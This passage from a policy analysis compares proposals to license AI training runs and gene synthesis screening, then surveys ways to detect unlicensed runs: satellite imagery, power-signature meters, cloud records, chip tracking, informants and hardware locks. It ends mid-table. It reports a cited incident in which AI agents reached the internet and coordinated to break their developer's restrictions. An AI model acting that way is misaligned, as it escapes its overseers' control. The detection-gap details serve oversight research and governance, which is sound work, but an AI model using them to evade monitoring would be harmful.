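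Liability gives a gatekeeper a reason to refuse customers who lack approval. A supplier loses a sale when it turns down a suspicious customer, so without liability it may prefer not to ask questions. The gatekeeper must also be able to tell who has approval. The doctors who implanted He Jiankui's edited embryos could have stopped his experiment, but he deceived them. Refusal also achieves little if the customer can go to another supplier. For AI, the obvious candidates for gatekeepers are chipmakers and cloud providers.

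Companies that make DNA to order are gatekeepers of this kind in biology. A laboratory sends a company the genetic sequence it wants, and the company makes the DNA and ships it. This service, called gene synthesis, supports work on new drugs and diagnostic tests, but the same DNA could help someone build a dangerous pathogen. Many companies therefore screen orders for hazardous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening lets a company turn away someone who would never have asked the government for permission, though it isn't pre-approval, since the customer doesn't need a license.

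Companies that sell synthetic DNA in the United States have no general legal duty to screen orders, according to *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2025* (2026), a briefing from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Many leading American companies already apply the standards that a new Senate bill would make compulsory, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), which welcomed the bill. But ARI quotes Emily Leproust, head of the synthesis company Twist Bioscience, as saying that while the vast majority of companies are good actors, some are not.

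A few such companies can undo much of the others' work. In the model, one company's refusal raises a customer's extra cost only by the trouble of finding another that will accept the order. Voluntary screening also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for the checks and turn away business that less careful competitors can take.

The federal government has used its spending to close part of the gap, as it did with ethics review. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes a 2024 federal screening framework that did not cover work without federal funding. A May 2025 executive order directed the White House science office to add ways of enforcing the framework and called for a strategy to achieve comprehensive screening where no federal money is involved.

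The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) would put the duty on suppliers, whoever their customers are. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis companies to screen both orders and customers. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill on January 29, 2026, according to Bergeson and Hutton's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, joined him. Companies would also undergo audits, and civil penalties could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company or other organization, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). PolicyRisk lists the bill only as introduced, so the duty doesn't yet exist in federal law. California's Assembly Bill 1864 seeks similar requirements within the state, according to The Scientist's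 *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion piece in favor of a national rule rather than separate state ones.

Some of the businesses the bill would regulate support it. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton lists Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks among the bill's endorsers. They may well be worried about misuse, but they would also benefit commercially if the law made their competitors pay for the same checks.

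Mandatory screening would let regulators focus on the companies that sell synthetic DNA instead of trying to find every customer who might misuse it. The companies are much easier to find because they have to advertise, take payments and ship packages, while a customer who plans to misuse the DNA has every reason to hide. One company that screens properly can also refuse many customers. ARI estimates that about 100,000 people worldwide could engineer pandemic viruses. The number is hard to verify, but if it is even roughly right, no agency could watch them all, and punishing one of them after a pandemic would be far too late.

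The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* describe screening as a stopgap while the government develops a broader biosecurity system. An American law would also have limited power over a foreign company that sells to foreign customers. Screening of those sales would still depend on other countries' laws and on what each company chose to do.

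## Proposals to license large AI training runs

Unlike the gene synthesis bill, most proposals to license AI would regulate developers rather than their suppliers. How a proposal would affect a developer that never applies therefore depends on what it covers, what it forbids and how it punishes violations.

Before a training run, a regulator can judge only the developer's plans, because nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do. The regulator can test the finished model before release, but by then the developer can use it internally and a thief can steal it.

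### The proposals of 2023

At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. Capability is a more direct measure of danger than the amount of computation used in a training run, but it is easier to dispute. A developer could argue that its model isn't capable enough to need a license.

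Later that month Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. It proposed licenses for both developers of highly capable models and the data centers that run them. Developers would notify the regulator before large training runs and test their models extensively before release. Because data centers would need licenses too, an unlicensed developer would have to find an operator willing to break the law as well. Microsoft rents out data centers, so it had a commercial interest in rules that favored established operators.

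In July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper about models whose capabilities could threaten public safety. They recommended safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and ways to enforce the standards, with licensing as one of the stricter options. They were also concerned that dangerous models spread easily, which suggests a reply to the objection that licensing can't restrain people who never apply. A criminal probably can't afford to train a frontier model, but he can use one that a company has released. If a regulator stops the release, he can't get the model, even if the regulator doesn't know he exists. This works only while few developers can train such models and those developers obey.

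Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, released a short framework for legislation that September. Companies would need a license from an independent oversight body to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep the license, they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment and report harmful incidents. The framework set no compute threshold and no specific penalty for working without a license.

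Other senators, including Angus King and Maggie Hassan, later introduced a bill to establish an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

### Reporting without permission

The first binding federal rule on large training runs was a reporting requirement in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023. Companies had to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, their measures to protect the resulting models from theft, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Companies did not need approval under the order, but failing to report violated it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

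The European Union's AI Act is harder to undo because it is legislation. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but it needs no approval to train or release the model.

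The AI Act also covers developers that never notify anyone. If the Commission finds out about such a model, it can itself classify the model as a systemic risk, and the same duties then apply. Fines can reach 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual sales or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. But these duties apply to models on the European market, so a developer that offers nothing in Europe is generally not covered.

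In the model of the careful and reckless companies, notification attracts more compliance than licensing. With the figures used earlier, the reckless company evaded a licensing rule until the chance of detection passed 45 percent. If it only has to notify, at the same cost of 10 as applying, it keeps 90 of its benefit of 100. If it hides, it also spends 10, and a 5 percent chance of the sanction of 200 costs it another 10 on average, which leaves 80. Even weak enforcement is therefore enough to make it notify. The authorities then know about the company, but it continues its reckless work unless they have some power to stop it.

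### Compulsory testing without a power to refuse

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on September 29, 2025, with S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced systems, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, to take part. On request, developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the trained parameters).

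The duty to take part in testing could begin before a model exists, since the bill's definition of a developer includes someone who takes steps to start a training run. The ban on deployment applies later, when the developer provides access to a system outside its own custody, including by releasing it as open source. A company could therefore use an advanced system internally and in secret without violating the ban, though it would still violate the testing duty.

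The bill does not let the Secretary of Energy block a release because a model did badly in its tests. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them, but a developer that cooperated fully could release the model even if it failed every test. A developer that refused to cooperate could not release its model, even if the model was safe. The bill therefore requires developers to participate but not to obtain approval, and it is less strict than the licensing framework its sponsors released in 2023.

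The bill could lead to a stricter system. Within 360 days of it becoming law, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements and proposals to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing. The department would also have to develop options for government control of superintelligence, potentially including nationalization. The testing program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

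A developer that never took part would face a minimum fine of $1 million a day, or $365 million over a full year. The bill sets no maximum fine but provides no prison sentence, so the penalty would have little effect on a company with hardly any assets. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

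### Voluntary access under the 2026 order

The Trump administration chose a voluntary approach. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, disclaims mandatory licensing and allows developers to share certain advanced models with the government before wider release. The Standard reports that the order rejects "overly burdensome regulation" while including national security measures.

The order lets nobody approve or refuse a training run and sets no penalty for a developer that declines to share a model. Such a developer is an out-of-scope actor. The government may still use other powers against it, as the Commerce Department did when it applied export controls to two of Anthropic's models that month. The careful company in the earlier example could decide whether to apply because it could estimate the cost, the chance of approval and the sanction, all of which are difficult to estimate under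 an informal system.

### A pause, then permission

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the strictest of the bills. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on September 23, 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both versions combine a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a system of prior approval.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, supports the ban by citing a July incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) reached the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. The sponsors also argue that AI companies have promised to halt development if it becomes unsafe but have taken no meaningful steps to do so.

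The permanent ban covers artificial superintelligence, which the sponsors have defined differently over time. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders and Casar released before the bill, covers systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The House bill covers AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields, according to The Standard. Both definitions also include systems that could disempower humanity.

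The ban also covers systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill lists six such characteristics, beginning with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions others, including the ability to deceive humans or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of these characteristics, even for internal use.

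The ban would cover many people who never apply for a license. An investor who paid for a secret project would violate it, and so, apparently, would someone who kept a copy of a prohibited open-weight model. Because the ban depends on what a system can do, a developer couldn't escape it just by using less computation. But the authorities would have to test a system to prove that it had a forbidden ability, which would be harder than proving that a training run exceeded a threshold.

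The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. It would cover Marlow, the invented company whose model was trained with exactly that many. Until the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one. Developers could not apply for approval during this period, so anyone who continued would be evading the pause.

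Roll Call reports that after the pause, companies would submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before deploying it publicly. Tom's Guide describes the first step as authorization to develop a model. If that is right, the department would have to judge a model before anyone could test it. If companies only had to submit their plans, the department would decide after training but before release.

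Company decision-makers and individuals acting without a company could receive up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* reports that other employees could be banned from the industry for 10 years. A company could forfeit assets and face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. The department could also order a company to disable a dangerous system or disconnect it from the internet.

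Dissolution means little to owners who set up a nearly empty company for one risky project, but prison can still deter them. The ban might also help because large training runs need skilled engineers, and engineers who could be barred from the industry for ten years have good reason to ask whether their employer has permission.

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. The sponsors said in their announcement that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research, and both abilities are on the bill's list of forbidden characteristics. This criticism is persuasive. If the law made every leading developer a violator on its first day, the government would have to choose whom to prosecute, and careful companies would have no clear way to comply. The sponsors might accept that result because they want to stop the leading developers, but a narrower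 definition would be easier to obey and enforce.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported in September that several AI company employees supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for a more measured approach. Democrats won control of both chambers on November 3, according to HK01. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support. The bills introduced in September will expire with the current Congress in January 2027, and Trump could veto a new version.

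### Charters for AI companies

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies rather than training runs. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, released on October 1, 2026, as a legislative framework, not an introduced bill. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter. Smaller companies would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. All charters would need renewal every ten years.

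A company with a charter would still need federal approval before releasing a high-risk system, and would have to show that the system is safe in an isolated government testing facility. Executives would certify their compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown of a system in use.

The charter requirement has no compute threshold, so a developer couldn't avoid it by training a smaller model. But the framework doesn't define "AI company", so it's unclear whether many potential non-applicants would need a charter. Depending on the definition, the requirement might cover a shop that sells a customized chatbot but not a university laboratory that trains a powerful model.

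The framework would also bar companies from owning both AI systems and AI infrastructure. Jayapal wants to stop chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them. The separation might make the charter rule harder to evade. A developer with its own data center doesn't have to ask anyone for computing power, but one that has to rent it could be refused if the data center's owner had a duty to check for a charter.

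Former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan, who endorsed the framework, compares it to the terms that banks, drug makers and nuclear operators must meet before doing business. The comparison supports requiring approval in advance more than it supports having Congress grant it. Banks usually apply to a specialist regulator, while Congress would have to vote on individual AI companies, so a safe company might have to wait because of an unrelated political dispute.

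### Audits and emergency orders

Two bipartisan proposals rely on audits and reporting, backed by a power to intervene. The FRONTIER Act is the more detailed of the two. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the sponsor named on the text of July 22, 2026. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a summary of the bill.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three groups. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would count as a frontier developer, and would have to publish a report on each new model by the time it is deployed and report serious safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish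 a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. For the largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending, a government-licensed organization would continually assess whether their safeguards were adequate.

None of these developers would need permission to train or release a model. The only licenses would be for the organizations that assess the largest ones. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, calls the proposal "a visibility bill at heart" with a "big stick" attached.

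The enforcement tool is an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out certain harmful acts without human oversight, or escaping control.

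Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding of imminent risk. Anyone bound by an order who violated it would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a willful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

These powers don't depend on an application, but the order takes effect only when the government serves it on the developer, so the government must know who the developer is. The order also binds the developer's affiliates and anyone who knows about the order and helps to defy it. It extends to modified versions of the model and to new models trained largely on its outputs. However, it would apparently not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had independently downloaded an open-weight copy before the order.

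The registration rule has a significant gap because a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending test to count as large. A laboratory that spent $2 billion of investors' money on training but sold nothing wouldn't have to register or undergo an audit. It would still have to report serious incidents, but if it didn't, the government might not know whom to ask. Officials couldn't close the gap by regulation, because a regulation could raise the bill's compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them.

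Developers that ignore their reporting or audit duties could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day. Because this maximum is the same for every developer, a single fine would deter the richest least. A company with just over $5 billion in revenue over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would be roughly a fifth of its daily revenue. For a company that had just passed the $50 million threshold, the same fine would be about 22 times its daily revenue.

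The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit informal licensing, although an official could still claim to be acting for another reason. The act would also block new state requirements on frontier AI transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its definition of auditing includes rules that require outside certification or approval before a model is trained or released, so a state probably couldn't create its own licensing system for catastrophic risks.

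Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026, and were still seeking advice on the text. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties for developers of frontier models, with outside checks on their work. The government could also use emergency authority to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. States would remain free to adopt stronger protections.

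Reporting combined with emergency orders burdens safe developers less than licensing does. But a developer that expects its report to trigger an emergency order has the same reason to hide as one that expects to be denied a license. A dangerous model also stays lawful until the Secretary acts, so it gets through if an overworked office does nothing.

### The proposals compared

The table lists the main rules and proposals by date. "Neither" means that a developer would not need approval before training or releasing a model.

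| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Approval before training or release? | Who decides | A developer that never applies or reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses | License to develop, with tests before release | Independent oversight body | No specific penalty |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Neither | Nobody | Violates the reporting duty |
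| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Neither | European Commission can restrict a model later | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Neither, but no release without joining the tests | Nobody; Department of Energy tests and advises | Fine of at least $1 million a day |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | None; voluntary | Neither | Developer chooses whether to share | No penalty in the order |
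| FRONTIER Act (2026) | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; extra duties for large companies | Neither | Secretary of Commerce can issue emergency orders | Up to $1 million per violation per day; more for defying an order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (2026) | At least 10²⁵ FLOP, or a forbidden ability | Release, and possibly training | Department of Artificial Intelligence | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution |
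| National AI Charter framework (2026) | Being an AI company | Charter to operate; approval to release high-risk systems | Congress or a new authority | Would have no right to operate |
| SAFE AI Act outline (2026) | Frontier models | Neither | Federal government in an emergency | Civil penalties |

### The constitutional question

The best constitutional argument against licensing rests on the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before someone speaks or publishes.

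One of the leading cases, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), began when Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state conceded that the censors would have approved the film. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the law didn't ensure a prompt decision by the censors or a prompt ruling by a court. It also held that the censor must bear the burden of proving that a film lacks constitutional protection.

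Whether AI licensing needs similar safeguards depends on whether building or releasing a model counts as speech. Opponents of licensing can cite the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held that source code can be speech and that the government's licensing rules for exporting encryption code were an unlawful prior restraint. The decision isn't binding precedent because the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government later relaxed the rules.

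Supporters of licensing can reply that the government may regulate what software does even if the code also expresses ideas. In 2001, another appeals court upheld an order barring a magazine from posting a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function. This argument is stronger for model weights, the billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training, because people can't read them as they read source code.

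This reply works best for a rule on training, because training is an industrial process that may never lead to publication. A ban on publishing weights is more vulnerable, particularly if researchers want to study and discuss them. The AI Risk Evaluation Act would restrict open-source releases, but officials couldn't refuse a release because they disliked what a model wrote, which helps the bill. Jayapal's framework is riskier in this respect, since Congress would decide every ten years whether a company whose chatbot answers political questions could stay in business.

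The FRONTIER Act has some of the safeguards the Court required in *Freedman*. A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving a provisional order. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and would bear the burden of justifying the order. But courts generally couldn't review a provisional order until there was a final one, so a developer might lose several weeks before a judge considered its case.

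A second objection is that the bill may not give fair notice, since constitutional due process requires a criminal law to be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. A researcher could struggle to tell whether a system has a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and might go to prison for guessing wrong. The sponsors can answer that the bill lists specific characteristics and that its prison terms require recklessness, which usually means ignoring a known risk. The list helps, but "greatly accelerate" remains hard to measure, a problem that a compute threshold avoids.

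Opponents might also question whether Congress can regulate a model that its developer never sells or shares. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid patients to grow marijuana at home for their own use, because home growing in aggregate could affect the national market. A large training run uses expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, so its connection to interstate commerce is much easier to show. Legal authority over private developers is therefore probably not the main obstacle. Similarly, professional resistance explains the failure to extend ethics review better than constitutional doubts do.

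A president acting alone has less power than Congress. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman couldn't seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War. President Biden based his reporting requirement for AI developers on the Defense Production Act of 1950. A president who wanted to forbid unlicensed training runs would also need a statute authorizing the ban, and a court might doubt that a law about reporting or exports went that far.

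The constitutional question also affects whether a non-applicant has broken the law. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a civil rights leader who had marched without a permit, saying that people may ignore a law requiring a license for speech if the law is unconstitutional on its face. But two years earlier, the Court had upheld the punishment of leaders of the same campaign who had disobeyed a judge's order instead of challenging it first. A developer that considered a licensing law unconstitutional might therefore proceed without a license and raise the argument only if prosecuted. The FRONTIER Act would make that strategy riskier. A developer could still argue that the law itself was unconstitutional, but it generally couldn't wait for the government to sue to enforce a final emergency order before disputing whether the order was justified.

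## Whether an unlicensed training run would be found

A government can't punish an unlicensed training run it doesn't know about. In the earlier example, the reckless company kept evading the rule until the chance of detection passed 45 percent. Supporters of licensing believe a government could detect large training runs at least that often, since they are harder to hide than a forged certificate or a vaccine trial in a private house.

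*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for thinking an unlicensed training run could be found. Large runs need physical sites that use a great deal of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and engineers can count the operations a computer performs. The chips also depend on few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced designs. A large site also employs many people, any of whom might disclose the run.

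*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first in November 2026, with computing equipment that can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2 follows at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. About 80 percent of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

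A developer needs much less than this to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in several of the proposals. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 2×10¹⁵ operations a second. If 10,000 of them ran at 40 percent of that speed, they would reach 10²⁶ in about five months while drawing roughly 10 MW. A site 100 times as large could finish in a day and a half. A regulator might therefore never find the smaller site, and might miss a short unlicensed run among the lawful work at the larger one even if it knew all about that site.

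### Finding the building

Outsiders can learn a lot about data centers without any legal powers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers start with news and company announcements, then search satellite images for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. They also use permits, which owners usually need to install diesel generators because the generators pollute the air. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers found the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana.

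Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 78 percent. The rest may be missing partly because its researchers concentrate on large sites that have opened since 2024, mostly in the United States. A government could also demand records that they can't get. Using older Epoch AI data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think about a million might remain unaccounted for after further work, which is a small share of the total but 100 times as many chips as the five-month run needs.

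Satellite images work well for finding sites above about 10 MW. A 10 MW building may cover only 2,000 square meters but needs cooling equipment that normally serves a much larger one. At 1 MW, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or hotel, and at 100 kilowatts, the whole facility fits in a 12-meter container. The 10 MW limit comes from a test in which a computer program recognized every larger site in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to fix the limit precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

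Even when a data center is visible, its user may be unknown. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) describes secrecy agreements between technology companies and local governments that keep residents from learning who is building nearby. Epoch AI often can't tell which AI company rents a site. A licensing office that could require answers would have less trouble learning who is building or renting a site.

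Electricity companies' records can also help identify possible sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, which a utility could hardly overlook. A data center also draws power steadily day and night, unlike an office, but so do cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges and some factories. A site with its own generators may not appear in a utility's records.

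As of 2026, a government could begin searching for large sites using existing satellite images, permits and utility records. It would find buildings full of chips, but these may be lawful.

### What the computers are doing

Data centers use the same kinds of chips to train models and to answer users' questions. To enforce a licensing rule, an inspector has to tell these activities apart.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose detecting training runs with a power meter that the operator doesn't control. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, which gives the site's power use a rhythm. Answering users' questions produces a more irregular pattern. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs from five minutes of data, with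 a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

At that rate, an inspector who treated each five-minute reading separately would get about three false alarms a day at every innocent site, so the inspector would need to combine readings over a longer period. The researchers tested the method only on simulated data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can trigger it. The regulator must already know about a site to have a meter there, and detecting training doesn't show that the run exceeded the threshold.

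Cloud providers, which rent out computers, have better information about the size of a training run. Ansari notes that they already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. Multiplying the chips' computing capacity by the time used gives a rough upper limit on the size of the customer's training run. In cooperative conditions, software has identified AI training from such data with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to evade detection.

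Several proposals would add identity checks like those banks do. A provider would find out who owns and runs the customer's business and what it wants the computers for. Under one version, the provider would also keep a running total of each customer's use and issue a warning as the total approached the legal threshold, without reading the customer's code or data. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, called for American providers to verify foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. Ansari classes identity checks as a near-term possibility, the next category after billing records, which providers already have.

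These checks suit a company like Pike, which rented its computers from cloud providers. Each provider knows only about its own customers, so the regulator would have to combine their records. A developer that owns its data center has no provider to check it. Spreading training over many sites weakens every method described so far, because no single site shows the size of the whole run.

### Following the chips

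A regulator could also track chips from the factory, using a registry that gives each advanced chip an identity and records its owner and location until it is destroyed. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking to remain more effective than searching for buildings as the amount of computation that matters falls, since officials can record a chip whether it goes into a group of 10,000 or 100. But if the registry began in 2026, millions of chips would already be in use, and officials would have to rely on owners to declare them or look for them in other ways.

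No comprehensive registry of this kind exists, but there is a way to check a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is nearby. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a Heritage Foundation commentary that supports tracking, says the technique's developers have demonstrated it on H100 chips. The technique typically identifies only the country a chip is in, so it wouldn't lead an inspector to a particular building.

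Congress has considered tracking mainly as a way to stop chip smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, but accounts of the bill's requirements conflict. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, relying on a congressional committee press release, says the bill requires location checks. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says it doesn't force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown and lets them count some existing business practices as security measures.

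Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in December to include a version of the measure in the annual defense bill. It had not yet become law. Even with compulsory location checks, the measure would do little about domestic evasion, because a developer that trained a model in Ohio without a license would pass every test of whether its chips had left the country.

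### People who know

The NIH learned Martin Cline's secret because other scientists were talking. A large training run involves many more potential informants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) mentions researchers, data center operators, air-conditioning technicians and equipment sellers, and proposes that officials interview such people to look for undeclared sites.

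*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programs as simple and ready to use, but says their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know and how loyal they are. If 200 people know about an illegal run and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. With ten people, the chance is about 10 percent. But employees' decisions aren't independent, because a company can hire people who share its aims, so 87 percent is probably too high for a determined group.

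A law could make each person more likely to come forward by offering money and protection from dismissal. In May 2026, the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would offer both to people who report illegal chip exports. They could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, and a credible report would have to lead to an investigation within 60 days, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

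The bill doesn't cover training runs. If Congress copied it for a licensing law, informants would have little to gain from exposing a company with no assets, because their reward would come out of a fine the company couldn't pay. A fixed reward from public funds would avoid this problem.

### Chips that need a license

Under all these methods, the developer can still start the run and hope nobody notices. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose chips that could block the run.

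Each AI chip or small group of chips would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Before a large training run, the second processor would check for a cryptographic license, a digital permit that only the licensing authority can produce, and block the run if there was none. The license would expire after a set time, so the authority could stop a developer by declining to renew it. This is more reliable than a remote "stop" command, which the chip's owner could keep from reaching the chip. Opening the enclosure would erase the chip's secret keys and might permanently disable it.

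If this worked, a developer that never applied for a license would own chips that couldn't carry out the prohibited run. The authorities wouldn't need to detect unlicensed runs, and the rule would bind people whom fines and prison don't deter, including ideological actors. This would be the most complete answer to the objection's third premise.

The system of chip locks doesn't exist yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect that making it highly secure could take several years. They also accept that it could govern only the models that need the most computation, because determined people will always have some chips without the locks. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to contain it. On that estimate, if chipmakers began at the end of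 2026, the locks would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

### Do falling costs defeat the search?

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that licensing would gain a few years at most, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability is falling.

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, and better training methods cut that requirement by a factor of three or six each year. The table shows the computation needed and the power a site would need to complete the run in five months with the same chips.

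| Years later | FLOP at threefold | Site power | FLOP at sixfold | Site power |
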